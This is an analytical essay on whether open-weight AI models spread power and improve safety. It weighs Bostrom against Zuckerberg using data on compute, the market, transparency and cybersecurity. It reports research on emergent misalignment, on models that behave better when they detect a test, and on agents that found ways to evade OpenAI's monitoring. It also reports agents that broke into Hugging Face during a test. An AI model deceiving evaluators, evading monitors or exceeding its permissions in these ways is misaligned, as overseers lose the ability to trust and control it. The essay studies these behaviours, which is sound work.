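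According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone has about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and it designed the chips that make up three-quarters of that share. This complicates Bostrom's contrast between established powers and lucky AI laboratories, because Google is both. Rule by an AI company could therefore turn out to be much the same as rule by those who already had wealth in 2016.

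The companies that own compute are often not the ones that use it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that those two and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, together had 20–30% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Even the best-known developers of closed models therefore depend on cloud companies. Many people who use open models also rent machines from the big cloud companies, so Amazon can earn money whether its customer runs Claude, which is closed, or Kimi, which is open.

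Differences between countries are just as large. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the processing power of about 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate combines the amount of heat the site's cooling units can remove, worked out from satellite photographs, with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, has about 14 times as much processing power, and would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of the interval. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

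Production figures show a similar gap, which suggests that the difference between sites isn't only due to China spreading its chips across more of them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates Huawei's total output of compute at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Investment differs too. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Export controls explain part of the gap, which supports Bostrom's view that governments can control compute. Chinese companies still supply most of the leading open-weight models, so a country can do a lot to spread access to AI with little of the world's compute.

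How many copies of a downloaded model someone can run depends on how much compute they have. One copy of Muse Spark Open takes up 816 GB, so it needs at least 11 chips with the H100's 80 GB of memory, and perhaps 16 in practice. A site with the capacity of Colossus 2, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could hold roughly 70,000 copies, each serving many requests at once. The owner of two high-end Apple computers can run one copy. That is plenty for drafting contracts or checking a diagnosis, but it would help much less in a contest with somebody who can use 70,000 copies on the same problem.

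### Who uses open models and who earns the money

If open models shifted economic power, one might expect them to take business from closed ones. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models processed 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter on average and earned over 95% of the revenue. Their share of revenue was higher because they cost about six times as much per token. At that ratio, 80% of the tokens would bring in 96% of the revenue.

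Many customers used a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving all this demand to the better open models would have cut average prices by over 70%, and that customers across the whole market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. The second figure is a big extrapolation, because their data came from a platform with just under 1% of the market. Benchmarks also don't measure reliability, the cost of switching or customers' distrust of foreign suppliers, so some of those customers probably had good reasons to use closed models.

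Usage has changed since then. Tunguz, an investor, found that open-weight models produced 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in a June 2026 snapshot, counting only traffic from models he could label as open or closed. On Vercel's similar service, open models processed 56% of tokens in August but received only 14% of estimated spending, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). This implies that a token from a closed model cost, on average, nearly eight times as much as one from an open model.

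Neither platform represents the whole market. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". The safest conclusion is that open models can handle a large share of the work while bringing in only a small share of the revenue.

Open models may distribute power even if they earn a small share of revenue, because customers may be keeping money that a monopolist would otherwise have taken. A clinic that pays an eighth as much for the same work is better off. But developers also use revenue to fund the next generation of models, which gives closed companies an advantage. In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert predicts that the leading closed laboratories will form an oligopoly like today's cloud market, while open models create more value in total but spread it over many firms. If that is right, open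 models will distribute income more widely than they distribute the ability to build frontier models.

### Power over the system

In *Nature* in 2024, David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known academic case against treating open models as a remedy for the concentration of power in AI. They agreed that open models let outsiders examine, reuse and build on a system. But they argued that openness alone leaves that concentration intact, because a few large companies still control the compute, much of the data and labour, and the software tools that developers rely on. They thought these companies could even strengthen their position by giving models away, since outsiders then improve the companies' technology and learn to use it.

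*Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) applied this criticism to Zuckerberg's essay. In her view, control of compute gives a company as much power to dominate as secret weights do, and Zuckerberg left decisions about compute to the companies that own it. She suggested requiring cloud companies to serve customers without discrimination, reserving some capacity in new data centres for schools, local governments and non-profits, and making owners disclose who gets their capacity and on what terms. If compute is the bottleneck, such rules would probably distribute power more than another release of weights would.

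Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, agreed with Zuckerberg's stated goal but raised a related objection the day the essay appeared. According to Shimabukuro's survey of the responses, Goertzel argued that balancing power among a system's users does not balance power over the system itself. If everyone's personal agent runs on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences, people have equal access to something that Meta controls. Goertzel compared this to "home ownership in a company town".

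The objection is strong against the free agents that Meta plans to run for billions of people. Meta could change, ration or withdraw them, and its users would have no say. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what people tell their agents, but privacy doesn't give people control over how the agents work. The objection is weaker against downloaded weights, because people who have them can keep using the model without the company that made it, although they still need somebody to train the next one.

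In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who supports open models, said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones. That goes too far, since users would also benefit from free models. But if many people build on one company's models, that company chooses what they build on. Openness checks power better when several developers compete to supply the weights.

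Defenders of open models can reply that people don't need to own a data centre to gain some power. One source of it is bargaining. A customer who can use an open model has no reason to pay more for a closed one than

cost of running the open model + extra value of the closed model

Suppose a closed model is worth $10,000 a month to a firm, while an open one is worth $8,000 and costs $1,000 to run. The closed supplier can charge at most $3,000 before the firm does better by switching. Without the open model, the supplier could charge almost $10,000. Competition from other closed models also holds prices down, but no supplier can buy an open model and withdraw it.

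This bargaining power depends on customers being willing to switch, and Nagle and Yue's results suggest that in 2025 many were not. Vercel's figures show that customers who switched to cheaper models saved money, but not that closed suppliers felt enough pressure to charge everyone else less. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reported that the average price of a token at Vercel fell by 23.2% as open models took the lead. But the average falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no supplier cuts a price. At the prices implied by Vercel's August figures, a rise in open models' share from 38% to 56% would account for the whole fall.

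A stronger reply is that open weights make users independent of a supplier. Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic could silently degrade some of its model's answers when a customer appeared to be using them to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, so they had some influence, but they needed Anthropic to listen. Someone running downloaded weights doesn't have to persuade anyone, because the model stays the same unless its user changes it. For a newspaper, a court or a foreign government, this may matter more than having a model that is a few months more advanced.

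Konwinski doesn't think open weights are enough, though. He wants a shared research organisation with frontier-scale compute, because universities can no longer work at the frontier on their own resources. He largely agrees with Widder, Whittaker and West on this. Open weights give users a way to avoid being exploited or cut off, but little say in what the leading developers build next.

### What a two-month lead is worth

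Zuckerberg put a high value on even a two-month lead because, he wrote, people always want the most advanced model or the most advanced one at a given price. This weakens the case that releasing weights after a delay equalises power. If open models stay three months behind, each release gives the people who rely on them a better model, but only one as good as the leader had three months earlier.

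Meta also staggers its releases. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that on the day of the essay, Meta opened its small model, Muse Glimmer, and said that weights for a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 would follow in the coming weeks. A delay of weeks would matter little to a hobbyist, but more to a company trying to win customers from Meta, because by Zuckerberg's own account those customers want the newest model.

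At the pace of progress that Mozilla estimated for closed models, a model with a two-month lead can complete tasks that are about 29% longer, and one with a three-month lead can complete tasks that are about 46% longer. An open model that already does what a doctor or a baker needs is no less useful to them because a better one exists. But when two firms bid on the same contract, or a hacker attacks a bank, the difference could decide who wins. If AI also speeds up AI research, whoever has the better model can use it to extend their lead.

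Zuckerberg was writing about commercial and national competition, and a two-month lead in attracting customers does not give a company global power. He is also consistent in one respect, since he opposes government reviews that would delay the public's access to new models. By his reasoning, delayed release still has value because it limits how long a company can keep a capability to itself. But he can't consistently treat a lead of a month or two as decisive between America and China while assuming that a similar lead gives American companies little power over everyone else.

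### Coups and government control

The worst case for concentrated power is a small group that uses AI to take over a state, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed in 2025. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. If AI can do their jobs, a leader no longer needs their consent. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns of AI workforces that obey one person, secret loyalties that a developer builds into its systems, and exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at things like planning, weapons development and hacking.

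Wide access does most to reduce the danger of a small group having exclusive access to capable AI. If the legislature, the courts and rival companies have AI about as capable as the plotters', they have a better chance of detecting and resisting a plot. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommended sharing capabilities with several independent groups. A developer can do this without publishing weights, by giving those groups accounts and enough compute to use the models. Publishing the weights would give more potential defenders access, and nobody could cut them off in a crisis. But it would also let plotters undo any training that makes the model refuse to help them.

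Even universal access to models does much less to reduce the other dangers. A president who commands an army of obedient robots doesn't need a better model than the public has, and a citizen with a downloaded model can't change whom the robots obey. Protection against that danger depends on rules about what military AI may do, and on people outside the chain of command who can check that it follows those rules.

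Zuckerberg wants individuals to have powerful AI partly as protection against government tyranny. But he also wants companies to give the government unfinished versions of their strongest models, along with engineers, so that it can fix weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets the finished models. He allows that the government may need "some period of advantage in using advanced systems". That might be sensible for protecting hospitals and power stations. But if the same access extends to planning and military work, and only the executive branch has it, it begins to resemble the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors feared. Giving the legislature access at the same time as the executive would be a better safeguard than releasing the model to the public later.

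Bostrom had considered a more orderly way for a government to gain control, by nationalising the leading AI projects. He thought openness could make this more or less likely, depending on what developers were open about. Disclosing their capabilities makes nationalisation more likely, because a government can see when and where to step in. Publishing science and code makes it less likely, because more people in more countries can build advanced AI and there is less secret material for a government to take. He also thought openness might encourage researchers to oppose such control.

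The concentration of compute weakens the protection Bostrom saw in open code. A government that wanted control of advanced AI could take over the large data centres on its territory without tracking down every copy of a model. These data centres are hard to hide because outside researchers can count their cooling units in satellite images. Citizens could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but the government would decide who trained the next ones.

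## Whether outside scrutiny makes AI safer

Even if open weights don't change who controls compute, they could make AI safer by letting outsiders find faults that developers miss. Bostrom and Zuckerberg come closest to agreeing on this argument for openness. But Bostrom asked why outsiders would help safety in particular, while Zuckerberg relied mostly on a comparison with ordinary software.

### Why outsiders might help

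Bostrom first objected that secrecy stops outside experts from making an AI system more capable as well as from making it safer. Openness that helped both kinds of work equally would just speed everything up, so outside scrutiny is a reason for openness only if outsiders help safety more than they help capability.

Bostrom thought outsiders might contribute more to safety than to capability, because people can fool themselves about safety more easily. A team that overrates its model's programming skills finds out when the programs fail, but it may not find out that it has overrated the model's safety until something goes badly wrong. Groupthink and optimism can therefore distort beliefs about safety more, leaving more for people who don't share the team's assumptions to correct. He suggested a parallel with the dispute over experiments that make dangerous flu viruses spread more easily, in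 which epidemiologists brought an outside view to the flu researchers' work.

Outsiders may also care more about safety than the company developing a model does. Safety is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whoever pays, so the company keeps much of the profit from a more capable model but only a small part of the benefit from avoiding a disaster. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them working on safety, and openness brings in 500 outsiders, 150 of whom work on safety. Safety's share of the work rises from 10% to about 17%, but the number of people improving capability also rises, from 900 to 1,250. This helps if safety depends mainly on its share of the effort, but it may do harm if safety research mainly needs more time before capabilities advance.

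Bostrom noted that the argument reverses for an exceptionally altruistic laboratory, since less conscientious outsiders would dilute its focus on safety. He added that most groups probably think of themselves as exceptionally altruistic and could use this as an excuse for secrecy. Outsiders may also prefer capability work because they find it more fun or a better way to show off.

The last benefit is foresight. Openness about capabilities could give people time to plan and, if the danger looks serious, attract more funding for work on the control problem.

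Closed developers now accept at least the argument about groupthink. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "blind spots" as one reason for inviting outside testers. The current disagreement is over what outsiders can examine and who chooses them.

### The comparison with Linux

Zuckerberg (2024), in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, compared AI to Linux, the free operating system that displaced the closed versions of Unix which big technology companies had built. Linux won partly because it became more secure, and he attributed the better security of open software to the number of people who can examine it. He expected open AI to be safer against unintended harm for the same reason. By unintended harm he meant anything from bad health advice to a model that copies itself or pursues a goal to humanity's detriment, and he thought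 this covered most of what people fear from AI. (Deliberate misuse needs a separate argument, about attackers and defenders.)

A case from the same year shows scrutiny of open software working well. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, and found a back door that one of the tool's maintainers had planted. Linux distributors quickly withdrew the affected versions. The case also shows the limits of scrutiny, because the back door had been public for about a month and Freund found it partly by luck.

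Someone who runs an open-weight model can notice odd behaviour, as Freund first did, but tracing the cause is much harder. A programmer can find and delete a faulty line of source code, but none of the 816 billion numbers in Muse Spark Open is an instruction to give bad advice. Researchers can sometimes connect a behaviour to a pattern inside the model, but only through experiments. Repair is also less certain, because fine-tuning can make a fault rarer but nobody can check every situation in which it might come back.

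The repair then has to reach users. Linux distributors send out security updates that many machines install automatically. Meta can publish corrected weights, but it can't recall the old ones or make anyone replace them, and models derived from the old weights may keep the fault. A company that runs a closed model can change it for all its customers overnight. It can also learn from how they use it, whereas Meta gives up the ability to see what people do with its released models, as an opinion piece in The Hill pointed out. Meta may therefore be slow to learn that one of them is giving dangerous health advice.

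Zuckerberg also expected Llama to be safer than closed models when people used it with Llama Guard, a separate model that screens requests and answers. But whoever runs Llama decides whether to use Llama Guard. The comparison with Linux therefore supports the claim that outsiders will find more faults in open models, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the models people use will have fewer faults.

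### What researchers have found using open weights

Researchers who have downloaded a model's weights can experiment on it without the developer's permission. They can record what happens inside the model as it answers, and change parts of it to see what difference that makes. They can also use fine-tuning to give it a known fault, then test whether their methods detect it. Because downloaded weights stay the same, another team can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, which is often impossible with a commercial service.

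Access to fine-tuning let outside researchers discover emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. OpenAI's GPT-4o then gave disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time. The original model never did. The effect also appeared, more weakly, in an open Qwen model, but discovering it required only OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, so it isn't a point in favour of open weights.

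Researchers needed the open models when they tried to explain the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained open models from three families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, while 99% were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, and in a larger one when the researchers trained only a tiny set of added weights at a single point in the network. In a companion paper, the same group found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the bad behaviour. Removing it made misaligned answers much rarer, even in models fine-tuned on different data.

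Outsiders could not have done this with GPT-4o, because OpenAI's service doesn't expose the model's internal activity. OpenAI's researchers could, and in the same month they reported internal features that control emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. So open weights weren't the only way to reach the explanation, but without them everyone else would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, found the kind of fault Zuckerberg had in mind. In November 2025 it published tests in which it had sent DeepSeek-R1 about 30,000 programming requests, some mentioning subjects that are politically sensitive in China. When a request did not mention these subjects, 19% of the resulting programs had serious security flaws. When the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights on its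 own machines, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not explain the result.

No ordinary user would have noticed a difference of this size. By a standard calculation, a tester needs about 400 answers of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause. It suggested that training the model to follow official Chinese positions might have had a side effect like emergent misalignment, but DeepSeek has not published the training data needed to settle the question. People who downloaded R1 still have the faulty version unless they have replaced it.

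Open weights also help researchers check models that behave better when they detect a test. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained Nvidia's adaptation of Meta's Llama to write code in one style when it classified its situation as a test and in another when it classified it as real use. By altering the model's internal activity, they made it behave during a test as it would in real use. They demonstrated this only on a harmless habit they had trained into the model themselves. But someone who can only send prompts to a model has no comparable way of checking whether it would behave as well in real use.

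It is less clear how much safety research relies on open models. About 44% of papers using a single model family used an open one, but that figure covers research in general. The share must be much higher in studies of models' internal workings, which outsiders can hardly do without open models. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it called open weights "part of how safety work advances across the field" but cited no example. Several existed by then, though most relied at least partly on Chinese models.

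### What a release leaves out

Developers of open models rarely publish the training data and training code along with the weights. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the account of the training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. This isn't for technical reasons, since a Swiss public consortium has released a national model with its data and training code.

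Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the best measure of what developers disclose. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they build a model, what the model is like, and what happens after release. The 13 companies in the latest edition, from December 2025, averaged 41 out of 100.

| Company | Score in 2025 | Releases weights of its main models |
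|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Yes |
| Meta | 31 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | Yes |
| Mistral | 18 | Some |
| xAI | 14 | Some older ones |
| Midjourney | 14 | No |

On average, the five developers that the index classed as open-weight outscored the eight closed ones in every area it covers. But DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average about 30, well below the overall mean, so the open group's lead comes entirely from its other two members, mainly IBM. Releasing weights automatically discloses some facts that Google and OpenAI withheld, such as a model's size, but it doesn't seem to lead companies to disclose more about anything else.

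Meta's record fits Zuckerberg's argument especially poorly. Stanford University (2025) reported that Meta's transparency score had fallen from 60 to 31 in a year. Stricter indicators may explain part of the drop, since the 2025 edition was the first to change them. But under the same indicators, only two other companies, OpenAI and Mistral, lost ten points or more. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to fifth in 2025, while Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, rose from fifth to second.

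Outsiders also can't examine a model before its release, or one that its developer never releases. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. Safety also depends heavily on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors all its AI agents and what it does when one misbehaves. Apollo cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Apollo says testing the finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development.

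Apollo was criticising how closed companies had used outside testers, but people who download a model also get a finished one. That model may also differ from the one in the company's own products. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it was going to release the weights, so outsiders who test it may not learn much about the Muse Spark that Meta runs itself.

### Access without release

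Companies can instead give a few outsiders access to their models. In a pilot early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta itself gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). The terms of such work have varied a lot. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

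Anthropic went further in October, when it announced that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their findings. However, EconoTimes noted in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information.

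METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen of its staff and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR could publish these conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

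METR's result concerns how a company works, so nobody could have learned it from downloaded weights. But readers can't check it themselves and have to decide how far to trust METR, whereas they can download R1 and repeat CrowdStrike's test. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

OpenAI's version is narrower. In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators employee-level access, and on 16 November the company named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but reached the same conclusion about access.

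Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest of the fixed-term stays, in which a team of six works inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether its models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

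The fourth group, Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. They will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish any results about it. This removes much of the public benefit of outside review, because no other outsiders can examine internal models. Transluce can give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused.

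Bostrom's argument about groupthink also raises a question about who the assessors are, since people in the same social circles may overlook the same problems. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR itself has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team. With open weights, the developer doesn't choose who examines the model, so a hostile security company can examine it as closely as a friendly non-profit can.

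Still, inside access has already produced at least one practical result. Before the November agreements, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing how well OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the test began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models. Outside researchers could not have found that gap by studying downloaded weights. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it has provisionally agreed to a second test.

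### Which kinds of openness help

This evidence fits Bostrom's approach of judging each kind of openness separately. He had almost no reservations about sharing safety methods, since other developers can use a better method whoever invented it. Research on emergent misalignment is a good example of the work he wanted shared, because any developer can use it to check its own models and it does little to help anyone build a stronger one.

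Bostrom also welcomed openness about goals, because it favours projects whose aims appeal to many people. If rivals expect to benefit from each other's success, they have less reason to cut corners to win. Krakovna proposed that a developer could publish the part of the code that defines an AI's goals and withhold the part that makes it good at achieving them. Outsiders could then check whether the goals reflected society's values without being able to build the system.

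This would work less well with today's models. A developer can publish the rules it wants a model to follow, but training may produce a model that behaves differently. In one experiment, models trained to write insecure code went on to talk about enslaving humans. Outsiders therefore have to test a model to find out whether it follows the rules. They can run some tests through a paid service, and more if they have the weights.

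Bostrom was more ambivalent about openness on capabilities, which helps society prepare but may also intensify the race by showing rivals how close they are. He foresaw that some developers would respond by disclosing their capabilities only to audiences they considered constructive. He also foresaw that people who favoured direct democracy would object that the stakes were too high to leave to insiders. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a disclosure of this kind, since it lets the public learn roughly how fast Anthropic is progressing without revealing its methods to rivals.

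Releasing weights doesn't fit easily into this ranking. It gives outsiders a capable system to test, which serves the purpose Bostrom cared about most, but it reveals little about how the developer made the system safe or what it is building next. Meta could publish much of that information without releasing weights, and its score of 31 suggests there is much more it could disclose.

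## Whether defenders with more compute can check attackers

Outside researchers can help a developer find faults it didn't intend, but they can't stop someone who downloads a model to do harm. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg answered that governments and other large institutions would have more compute than such people and could check them. His 2026 essay for Meta compares this to a free society, where ordinary people have tools that can do harm but the police and the army have more weapons and better intelligence.

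Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Open release gives attackers and defenders models of about the same generation.
2. Defenders have more compute than attackers.
3. When two sides have similar models, the one with more compute wins.
4. So defenders can keep attackers in check, and wide release is safe.

The 2026 essay follows its thought experiment about lawyers with one about computer security. If only one person had a superintelligent security expert, that person could probably break into almost any system. If everyone had one, Zuckerberg argued, the experts would harden and update every system, making them all safer than they are today.

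Both sides in a lawsuit argue the same case, but a hacker can choose among millions of systems and needs only one that nobody has updated.

Defenders have more compute in total if they include the five American companies that own 71% of the world's AI compute. A small hospital facing a ransomware gang controls none of that compute, but it still benefits because the company that makes its software can search for flaws once and send the fixes to every customer. The premise that defenders have more compute therefore holds best for popular, well-maintained software, and worst for old equipment and programs that only a few organisations use.

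More compute also makes a given model better at hacking. In tests by Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks that take humans 3.1 hours when it was allowed two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it was allowed ten million. The length of task that models could complete had recently been doubling every 5.7 months, so the fivefold increase in tokens matched about ten months of progress. This supports Zuckerberg's argument, since a well-funded defender can get much more out of the same model. But an attacker who concentrates on a single target can also use five times as many tokens on it, which would more than make up for using an open model that is a few months behind.

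### When effort favours the defender

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more in a technology, this often helps attackers at first and defenders later. The search for software flaws was one of their main examples.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, attackers search with effort *x*, and defenders search *m* times as hard. Attackers find any given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−*x*), and defenders miss it with probability e^(−*mx*). If defenders fix everything they find, the average number of flaws that attackers can use is

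*N* (1 − e^(−*x*)) e^(−*mx*)

Better AI raises *x* for everyone. For a program with 1,000 flaws, the results are:

| Attackers' effort (*x*) | Chance they find a given flaw | Usable flaws, equal effort | Usable flaws, defenders search ten times as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 10 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 86 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 26% | 192 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 250 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 95% | 47 | almost 0 |

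If both sides search equally hard, better AI makes the program less safe until attackers can find about half of the flaws, and safer after that. If defenders search ten times as hard, the worst point comes sooner and is much less bad. Zuckerberg's thought experiment describes the bottom of the table, where defenders have found nearly every flaw. He wrote that his claim would be "definitively true" once superintelligence makes most of the world's code verifiably secure. That may well be right, but a criminal needs only one or two of the 35 usable flaws, and AI has to improve through the middle rows of the table before it reaches the bottom.

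The model also assumes that defenders can fix what they find. Bostrom's objection concerns technologies for which they can't. In the 2016 paper, Bostrom imagined that mature biotechnology makes it cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protecting against it stays prohibitively expensive. Somebody would eventually release it, perhaps by accident, in a war or as part of a blackmail attempt. If each of *n* independent groups has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

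1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 0.1%, the yearly chance of at least one release is 1% for ten groups and 63% for a thousand. Extra compute helps defenders only if it makes a release less likely or protection cheaper. Bostrom asked whether attackers might have such an advantage in some field, including cyberwarfare and drones, but he didn't claim that they would in biology or any other technology. This possibility was one of his reasons for taking an interest in a singleton. Zuckerberg's argument requires that defenders can win in every field where AI gives many people dangerous abilities, while a single exception could be enough to justify Bostrom's worry.

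### How long defenders need

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better algorithms and chips let more people afford any given capability, while also letting those with the largest budgets reach new ones. The biggest developers therefore tend to encounter a dangerous capability first, and can use their lead to warn others and help build defences.

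For open weights, this implies a condition. Defenders are ready in time only if

lag > time to get access + time to find the flaws + time to write the fixes + time to install them

The lag that matters here is in the dangerous skill itself. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months in October, compared with three or four for AI in general. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the scores behind this estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warned that some scores come from only a few tests.

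Other measurements give similar or somewhat shorter lags. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks. The best known of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the model four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the simulated attacks. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

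To see whether six to seven months is enough, suppose defenders get access to the best closed model at once and take 30 days to find a flaw. The software's maker then uses the 90 days that security researchers customarily allow before they publish. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to install fixes for half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. On these figures, half of the affected systems are safe after

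30 + 90 + 55 = 175 days

which is just under six months. A lag of six to seven months leaves between one and five weeks to spare for that half. Verizon found that about 8% of such flaws were still open after a year, so the slowest organisations miss the deadline by a long way.

Epoch AI's figure also slightly overstates the defenders' head start, because it counts back from October. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, about 140 days later. That is 35 days too short for even half of the systems in the example. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was holding the weights back for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners used the model in controlled settings. That delay gives defenders little extra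 time, since installing fixes alone takes months.

None of these durations is fixed, though. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, about as many as the roughly 420 it fixed in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate, *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). AI has clearly shortened the time it takes to find flaws and write fixes. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* argues that getting the fixes installed is now the hard part.

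### What attackers can do with a published fix

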